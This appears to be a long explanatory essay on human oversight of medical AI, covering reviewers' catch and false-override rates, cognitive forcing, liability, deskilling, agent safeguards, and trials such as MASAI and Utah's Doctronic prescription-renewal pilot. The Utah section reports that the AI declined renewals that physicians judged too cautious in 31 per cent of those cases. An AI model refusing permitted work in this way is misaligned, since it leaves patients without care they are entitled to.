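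Other trials have found less evidence of deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who hadn't, and could not reliably tell them apart. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when it was wrong. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of a model's responses, and the researchers concluded that cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught them. Because the 6.5 per cent figure is based on cardiologists' reports, it may leave out fabrications they missed.

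## Whether users can act on a disagreement

A user who notices a wrong output still has to change what happens next. A radiologist can take seconds to leave out of the report a bleed that the software flagged by mistake, but if the software has put a scan with a real bleed at the back of the worklist, fixing that may take a phone call. Where disagreeing takes much more effort than agreeing, users will leave some errors uncorrected even though they have noticed them.

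Most systems offer some mixture of five controls. The examples are illustrative.

| Control | Example | Cost to the user | What stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The radiologist reports no bleed and leaves the shading alone. | Almost nothing | The flag stays on the scan, where a colleague may act on it. |
| Edit | A doctor corrects a drafted note. | Time to compare the draft with the source | Anything the doctor did not check |
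| Override | A quality reviewer changes "low risk" to "high risk". | A few clicks, a written reason and perhaps an investigation | The next rating of the same kind |
| Escalate | A radiologist asks a colleague to settle a doubtful case. | The colleague's time, and a delay | The original output, until the colleague answers |
| Switch off | A department suspends the tool. | A manager's approval, and the loss of the correct outputs too | Decisions that staff have already made with it |

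Acting on a disagreement can also create work for other people. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated what would happen if AI replaced one of the two people who read each mammogram. Ordinary human reads fell from 249,916 to 133,943, but arbitration reads, in which someone settles a disagreement, rose from 7,740 to 12,408. The total workload still fell by 32 per cent, even with each arbitration counted as five ordinary reads. A hospital whose arbitrators are already overworked would gain less than that figure suggests.

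Checking also takes time when the user ends up agreeing. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, median reading time rose from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior radiologist and from 89 to 103 seconds for a senior one, or about ten extra minutes each over forty scans.

### Who answers first

A hospital can show users the AI's answer before they start, alongside the case, or only after they have recorded their own. Answering first should protect users from anchoring on a wrong suggestion, but it seems to make them more independent of the AI even when the AI is right.

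In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's answers with the image. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
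| Right overall | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice did slightly better when that advice was wrong, though the four-point gap could easily be chance in a study this small. They gained nothing overall because the AI was right 94 per cent of the time, more often than they were. Answering first did not take longer, which surprised the researchers.

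Users who answered before seeing the AI's answers rarely reconsidered. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5 per cent of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. They were also less inclined to treat a disagreement as a warning than users who saw the AI's answers from the start. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the other group.

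*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 70 American physicians did better on difficult written cases when they saw the opinion of a customised GPT-4 before or after giving their own answers. Those who saw it first scored 85 per cent, while those who saw it second improved from 75 to 82 per cent. The three-point gap between the groups could be chance, but the AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688, though this difference could be chance too. The AI alone scored nearly 90 per cent, so any workflow that led physicians to follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The scores are therefore weak evidence of which order would help physicians catch the AI's mistakes.

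The second opinion in this trial may not have been independent either, because physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but judging by the transcripts, it did not always do so. If a hospital wants an independent second opinion from a language model, the software should probably withhold the physician's answer until the model has given its own.

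People who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's can still abandon a correct one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. Of these switches, 29 were right and 38 were wrong. A larger share would be right with a more accurate AI. Wrong switches were no more common under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were less accurate.

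### Making users stop and think

Having users give their own answer before they see the AI's is one example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Clinicians used such methods before AI, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants, all members of the public, looked at photographs of meals and had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

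When the AI was wrong, participants who were shown its suggestion straight away chose the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27 per cent, but participants with no AI chose correctly 49 per cent of the time.

Across all questions, accuracy was 57 per cent with forcing and 56 without. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the improvement on those should have added nearly five points to overall accuracy. Participants presumably lost most of that gain by rejecting good suggestions. A hospital might accept this trade if wrong advice could kill a patient and rejecting good advice only led to another test.

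Users may not readily accept a forced wait. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A radiologist who had to wait 30 seconds for each of 100 outputs would also spend 50 minutes of the shift waiting.

### What an override rate can hide

Hospitals can easily count how often users overrule a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) measured this for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, using 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists over twelve years. In the first year with AI, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it detected. They were 13 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI when it found no clot.

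A 30 per cent rejection rate does not by itself show how well the radiologists oversaw the AI. Their oversight would be perfect if 30 per cent of the AI's detections were false and they rejected exactly those, but if only 10 per cent were false, they would have dismissed at least 20 real clots in every 100 detections. The rate also depends partly on the radiologist. Female radiologists, for example, were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to reject a detected clot.

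A very high override rate can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital gets 1,000 alerts from Epic's original sepsis model, of which 120 are real, about the same share as at Michigan. If staff dismiss 880 alerts, the override rate is 88 per cent whether they check each patient well or dismiss alerts at random to get through the shift. With good checks they may dismiss only the false alarms, but at random they would dismiss about 106 of the 120 real cases.

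The number of alerts partly determines which of these happens. At two minutes per alert, checking all 1,000 takes 33 hours, and 29 of those hours go to false alarms. Epic's newer model produces 21 to 35 alerts for each case it finds that began in hospital, and checking those would take 42 to 70 minutes at the same pace. A hospital that wants more careful checks may have to raise the alert threshold and accept that the model will flag fewer real cases.

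A low override rate may mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is looking. To find out, the hospital has to compare users' decisions with the right answers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* did this for 1,760 readings in which a radiologist reviewed a first reading by either AI or another radiologist:

| | Second reader kept the result | Second reader changed the result |
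|---|---|---|
| **First reading right** | 1,246 | 68 |
| **First reading wrong** | 233 | 213 |

The second readers changed 16 per cent of the results. About three-quarters of these changes were corrections, but the readers still missed more than half of the errors.

They dismissed 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms involving large, harmless calcifications but only 21 per cent of those involving benign masses. They also seemed warier of AI than of colleagues, as the odds that they would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from AI. Even so, accuracy was lower after an AI reading (81 per cent) than after a colleague's (85 per cent), because the AI had raised more false alarms.

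### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Doctors who overrule AI may also worry about being sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain. Nearly three-quarters of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too and about 56 per cent when no AI was involved.

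When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. A hospital that measures its software's error rates may therefore protect its patients and also help its staff in court.

When the radiologist reads the scan also matters to jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a second experiment by members of the same team, with 282 participants. In the case they judged, the AI had flagged a bleed and the radiologist had wrongly dismissed it. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

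The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the second reading protected the radiologist without helping the patient. The experiment also can't show whether jurors were influenced by the order of the readings or just by the extra one. Still, a hospital could adopt the two-read workflow for legal reasons, even though the evidence that it makes radiologists more accurate is limited.

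A third experiment, with American and German participants, separates disagreeing with AI from departing from ordinary medical practice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor gave either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and asked participants to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. The participants included German physicians, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

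| Dose given | AI's advice | American public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.7 | 5.3 |

For either dose, the doctor got a better average rating when the AI had recommended that dose than when it had recommended the other, though the difference could be due to chance for German physicians judging the standard dose. The doctor who went against both the AI and standard practice got the worst rating. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, doctors got similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected the advice, so doctors who stick to standard care against an AI's advice seem to run no special risk.

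All three experiments used short written cases without lawyers or witnesses, and most real claims settle out of court, so the results may not predict how real lawsuits end. But doctors respond to the risk they perceive. Grayson Baird, an author of both radiology experiments, argues that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag may be sued, while wrongly accepting one more often leads to an unnecessary test, which few patients sue over. *Radiologist burnout* adds that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could later find a dismissed flag.

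### Whether doctors feel free to disagree

*Radiologist burnout* presents AI as a threat to radiologists' autonomy. If software interpreted scans alone, radiologists would have to give up control to a system they knew to be imperfect, and might suffer moral injury, the distress of taking part in care they believe to be wrong. They might still be blamed for errors. In a European survey the article cites, 41 per cent of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent wanted them to share it with the manufacturer.

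In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used software that recommends antibiotics for sepsis. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy. One said that disagreeing with an AI would not make them question themselves because no AI could match their experience, but another said that a disagreement would make them feel uncertain.

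Some of the seven worried more about their employers. They expected AI to cut costs and thought this could put pressure on physicians. One imagined health insurers pushing hospitals to follow the AI's recommendations. A physician there would keep the formal right to choose another antibiotic, but might have to justify the choice every time. Others feared that physicians would stop reasoning for themselves.

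Seven interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the researchers were mainly testing their questions. The participants were also commenting on a tool that only gave advice. All seven thought AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers, but hospital managers and insurers may be the ones who decide whether it does.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor who relies on AI for long enough might lose the skill needed to overrule it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely in others. According to Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 per cent after.

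That is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors. But this was an observational before-and-after study, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If doctors could choose when to use the AI, they may have used it for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas and examined the others without it. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs confirming.

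A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
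|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after losing access to the AI. The less experienced doctors improved while they had it, but the trial could not show that they kept the gain.

The Norwegian trial tested doctors after AI had been taken away, whereas Budzyń and colleagues tested them while they were still using it for other patients, so the trial was not a true replication. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors had little to lose when the AI was removed, since it never raised their detection rate and they may not have relied on it much. Their results are also compatible with a fall in detection rate to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the earlier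 study.

Learning with AI from the start may have a different effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doing so improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

### When the software acts first

All the experiments above gave users a chance to decide before anything happened to a patient. AI agents can remove that chance because they carry out tasks themselves, such as ordering a blood test or changing a pump's settings. The head CT software already acts on its own in a limited way when it reorders the worklist before a radiologist has looked at the scan.

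A nurse can stop a wrong suggestion from ordinary decision support by ignoring it. But an agent acts without waiting for the nurse, who has to learn that it has acted, decide that the action was wrong and undo it in time. If the agent orders an unnecessary blood test and nobody will take the sample for 40 minutes, the nurse has that long to cancel the order. If it gives too much insulin, staff can only treat the effects.

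The hospital therefore has to build in some controls before the agent starts. It can require a person's approval for anything that staff cannot undo, and delay other actions long enough for someone to cancel them. It can also limit what the agent may do, but a limit on each action may not be enough. If an agent may raise an insulin infusion by up to 10 per cent at a time, ten such increases would multiply the rate by about 2.6. The hospital would also need to cap the total change since a person last approved the rate.

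Notifications help only if staff have time to read them. An agent that reports each of its 200 daily actions creates the same problem as a system with too many alerts. A list of only the unusual or hard-to-reverse actions would be easier to check, but someone would still need to review a sample of the rest in case the agent had misjudged which ones were routine.

Stopping the agent can cause harm too. If a stop button also cuts off the insulin, a patient who depends on it could become dangerously ill. It would usually be safer for the pump to return to the last rate a person approved and for an alarm to call a nurse. The nurse must then be able to set the rate by hand, perhaps after a year in which the agent has done it every night.

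## When the system is more accurate than its overseer

A reviewer can be worse at a task than the system and still help, as long as they mostly step in when the system is wrong. For example, an agent that sets insulin doses every night may do it better than the nurse who has to check them. The hospital can't decide whether the check is worth having just by comparing the nurse's accuracy with the agent's.

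### When review removes more errors than it adds

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong outputs than they spoil correct ones. For a system that is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, and a reviewer with a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *w*, this means:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

This is the same as *e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*). A reviewer with a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 2 per cent therefore reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than 4.8 per cent of the time. For 1,000 outputs:

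| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

The reviewer performs equally well in every row. At an error rate of 1 per cent, they could wrongly change no more than about one correct output in 250 and still break even.

This calculation treats every error as equally serious and ignores the cost of the reviewer's time. It also assumes that *c* and *w* stay fixed as the system improves, which is doubtful. Users tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. The false override rate may also fall as users come to trust the system. If a reviewer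 approves everything, the hospital pays for a check that doesn't change the number of errors.

### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

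According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses behind that average occurred in decision tasks, while people and AI together did better at creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect.

In *AutoAnalysis*, a later and larger analysis covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). However, only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also measured different things, including speed and creative quality, so −0.35 is not an estimate for a radiology department. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but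 this is a correlation across studies.

Some medical studies also report all three results. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists these:

| Task and model | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management reasoning, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Right diagnosis among ten suggestions, a version of PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

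The physicians in the first study gained almost nothing from a model that was far better than they were, while those in the second nearly matched the model. All three studies used tidy written cases and models that are now old. The physicians could consult the AI while they worked, so the middle column mostly measures how well they used advice. They might have scored very differently if the AI had written a finished answer for them to approve or change.

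Accuracy comparisons also depend on how researchers score the answers. In a 2026 study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 model scored 89 per cent on management reasoning, compared with 34 per cent for physicians. The blogger allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring gave points for each of 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model could therefore score well by listing everything. If the objection is right, the score is of little use for estimating how often a reviewer would need to remove something from the model's answer.

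### MAI-DxO

Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system can ask for more details about a simulated patient, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 complex cases. Physicians found it in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

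The study compared the system with individual physicians and did not include specialist teams, who might handle such complex cases in practice. These comparisons also don't show what would happen if a physician reviewed the system's diagnoses. A physician who replaced the diagnosis with their own every time they disagreed would be right 36 per cent of the time, the same as without the system. But the system is wrong in 17 per cent of the complex cases. A reviewer who corrected 40 per cent of these errors and wrongly overrode 2 per cent of the correct diagnoses would reduce the errors per 1,000 cases from 170 to about 119. So review could help if physicians can recognise the system's mistakes in cases they mostly could not have solved themselves.

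Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study should show whether the system remains accurate with real patients, but not how well physicians would correct its errors, because they will make their assessments without seeing its output.

### The Swedish mammography trial

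The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes both uses of the software.

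Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI, and did 44.2 per cent less reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. False positives did not rise significantly. In the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12 per cent less common with AI, but this could have been chance. The trial met its aim of showing that AI support did not make interval cancers more common.

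The Swedish programme could therefore give up most second readings without finding fewer cancers. But the trial introduced decision support as well as choosing which scans got two readers, and its results can't separate the effects of these two changes. The decision support may have helped the one remaining radiologist find cancers that the second would otherwise have caught. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that software could clear women by itself.

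Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing that. AI alone found 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval of 93 to 104 per cent. But scans that the AI flagged went to a consensus meeting, so people still helped decide which women to recall even under "AI alone". The radiologists also read every scan in the study, so no woman depended on the AI to detect her cancer.

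### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), public policy professor Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. Green argues that these policies can make things worse because agencies can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that someone will check it. This gives the system unearned legitimacy and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for its faults. Green also told the *Financial Times* that overseers tend to have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Ford School's *In the Media* (2025).

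A hospital could truthfully tell patients that a doctor approves every result, even if the doctor misses six of every ten errors. The assurance might also make managers less willing to pay for better software or to stop using a bad tool.

A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper on "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame and protect the technology, even when the operator had little control over what happened. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that human review at technology companies moves the burden from the company to reviewers with little power. A radiologist who has ten seconds for each flagged scan and signs every report is in much the same position.

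Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong for some hospital work. Pharmacists who could compare two photographs of pills caught about four in five of an AI's errors. The concern about legitimacy is harder to answer, because it applies wherever nobody has measured what share of errors people catch, even if that share is high.

### What a reviewer can add

People often have information that the system lacks. A source quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while the AI that renews the prescription cannot. A reviewer with such information can catch errors that no amount of computing power would have prevented, but only if they have it during the review. A physician who approves a renewal from a file that the AI compiled may have no more information about the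 patient than the AI does.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose each error the reviewer catches would have done *K* times as much harm as each error the reviewer adds. Review then reduces harm if *K* × *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*. For the reviewer in the table, with an error rate of 1 per cent, *K* must exceed about 5.

In the pill experiment, pharmacists who saw no uncertainty display caught about 81 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly overruled about 3 per cent of its correct outputs. Suppose these rates held if the AI were wrong only 2 per cent of the time, roughly its normal error rate. In 10,000 prescriptions, pharmacists would catch 162 of the 200 errors and wrongly overrule 294 correct outputs. By a simple count, their review would increase the errors from 200 to 332. Few people would want pharmacists to stop checking, though, because most of those overrides would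 only mean a second look at the right pills. Review is worthwhile here if *K* is more than about 1.8.

This doesn't justify every review. A radiologist who dismisses a real bleed that the system flagged adds an error as serious as any they might catch. A hospital therefore needs to know which correct outputs its staff change, and how many.

A third reply is that someone must answer to the patient. If an AI system harms a patient, the patient will want a person to explain what happened, put it right if possible and accept responsibility. This is a good reason to have a named doctor in charge of the patient's care, but a weaker reason to have a doctor approve every output, because a doctor who spends only a few seconds on approval may be unable to explain anything. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions the assumption that human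 review is enough to preserve accountability. The company or hospital could also answer for the error, and pay for it, even if no one had reviewed that case.

### Systems with permission to act alone

Some medical software already works without a person approving each result. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. No doctor has to interpret the images first. The FDA has since authorised similar systems, such as EyeArt.

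The safeguards for IDx-DR are mostly limits on what it does. It is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, it looks only for that disease, and it rejects poor-quality photographs. In its main trial, which enrolled 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent (Abràmoff et al., 2018). Every patient it refers should see an eye specialist, who can correct false alarms. Nobody checks the patients it clears, including the roughly one in eight people with the disease whom it misses. Those it misses have to rely on next year's screening, which is more acceptable for a disease that usually develops slowly than it would be for a bleed in the brain.

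Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions. Its 12-month pilot with the company Doctronic began in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

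The state describes the safeguards in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time. Human review decreases in three phases:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
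2. The AI issues renewals, and clinicians review them soon afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases.
3. The AI issues renewals, and clinicians check a random sample.

Under the agreement, Doctronic must report every month how often physicians agree with the AI, and must report any harm it learns of. Anyone harmed can still sue the company, and the state can end the pilot at any time. Doctronic has a malpractice policy for its AI, but the law professor Michelle Mello says the courts have not yet worked out who is liable, as Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports.

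In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which called for an immediate suspension. The state refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answer is reasonable for the first phase, but it is the kind of reassurance that worries Green, because it treats the physicians' review as proof of safety before anyone knows how many errors they catch.

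Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. They asked for more information on the rest, which a second physician usually thought unnecessary. Many of these queries may have been false overrides, but the second physician could also have been wrong. The AI had declined to renew in the other 28 per cent of cases, and physicians judged 31 per cent of those decisions too cautious.

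These figures give neither a catch rate nor a false override rate. Physicians who agreed with the AI may have missed the same problem, especially since they relied on information the AI had gathered. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, though the state has started an independent review. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also examined whether to require access to a patient's existing health record, which could give both the AI and its reviewers more information.

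After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

Utah has nevertheless expanded the programme. In October 2026 it added pilots for renewals, first prescriptions for acne and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Doctors must still review every case in the acne pilot (*Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, KLIF, 2026). Stevens reports that outside evaluators will take part (*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

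### Selecting cases, auditing samples and testing first

A hospital that doesn't review every output can still review the risky ones. Suppose software makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 6 of them are among 100 outputs that the hospital can identify as risky. If the reviewer from the table checked only those 100, they would catch 2.4 errors on average and introduce 1.9 new ones, so the total would fall from 10 to 9.5. Reviewing the other 900 as well would catch 1.6 more errors but introduce 18. If the reviewer could use the time saved by skipping those 900 to catch 80 per cent of the errors in the risky group, the total would fall to about 7.

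The hospital could review only outputs with low confidence scores, or only those where a mistake would be especially dangerous. Either way, errors in the other outputs get no review, and a software update can change which errors those are. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study with Norwegian data, compared the software version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Both gave the top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader, though a second reader might not have seen those cancers either.

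Auditing a random sample can reveal whether a system is getting worse, and it lets auditors spend more time on each case. But a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If 1 per cent of outputs contain errors, an auditor who catches 40 per cent of them will find none in a sample of 100 about two times in three. Even an auditor who catches every error needs a large sample. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians were to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. If they found no harmful renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

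An audit after the event also comes too late to help the patients affected, unless someone can still undo the error. Medicines factories usually have time to catch errors, because they hold each batch before shipping it. A quality manager could audit a sample of "low risk" ratings during that time and stop the shipment if one proved wrong.

Better testing before use can reduce the error rate for every patient, including those whose cases nobody will review, but the tests have to measure harm directly. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a test of 31 language models in which the worst had the potential to cause severe harm in 22.2 per cent of cases. The models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge, so a high exam score is a poor guide to how much supervision a model needs. Testing before use can't cover scanners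 the hospital buys later or new versions of the system, so a hospital that drops routine review would still need audits.

Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A hospital could apply the evidence requirement to its own staff by giving them cases with known answers and measuring how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they change. If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the hospital's radiologists catch 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly change 2 per cent of its correct outputs, having them check every scan would be hard to justify unless the errors they caught were much more serious than the ones they added.
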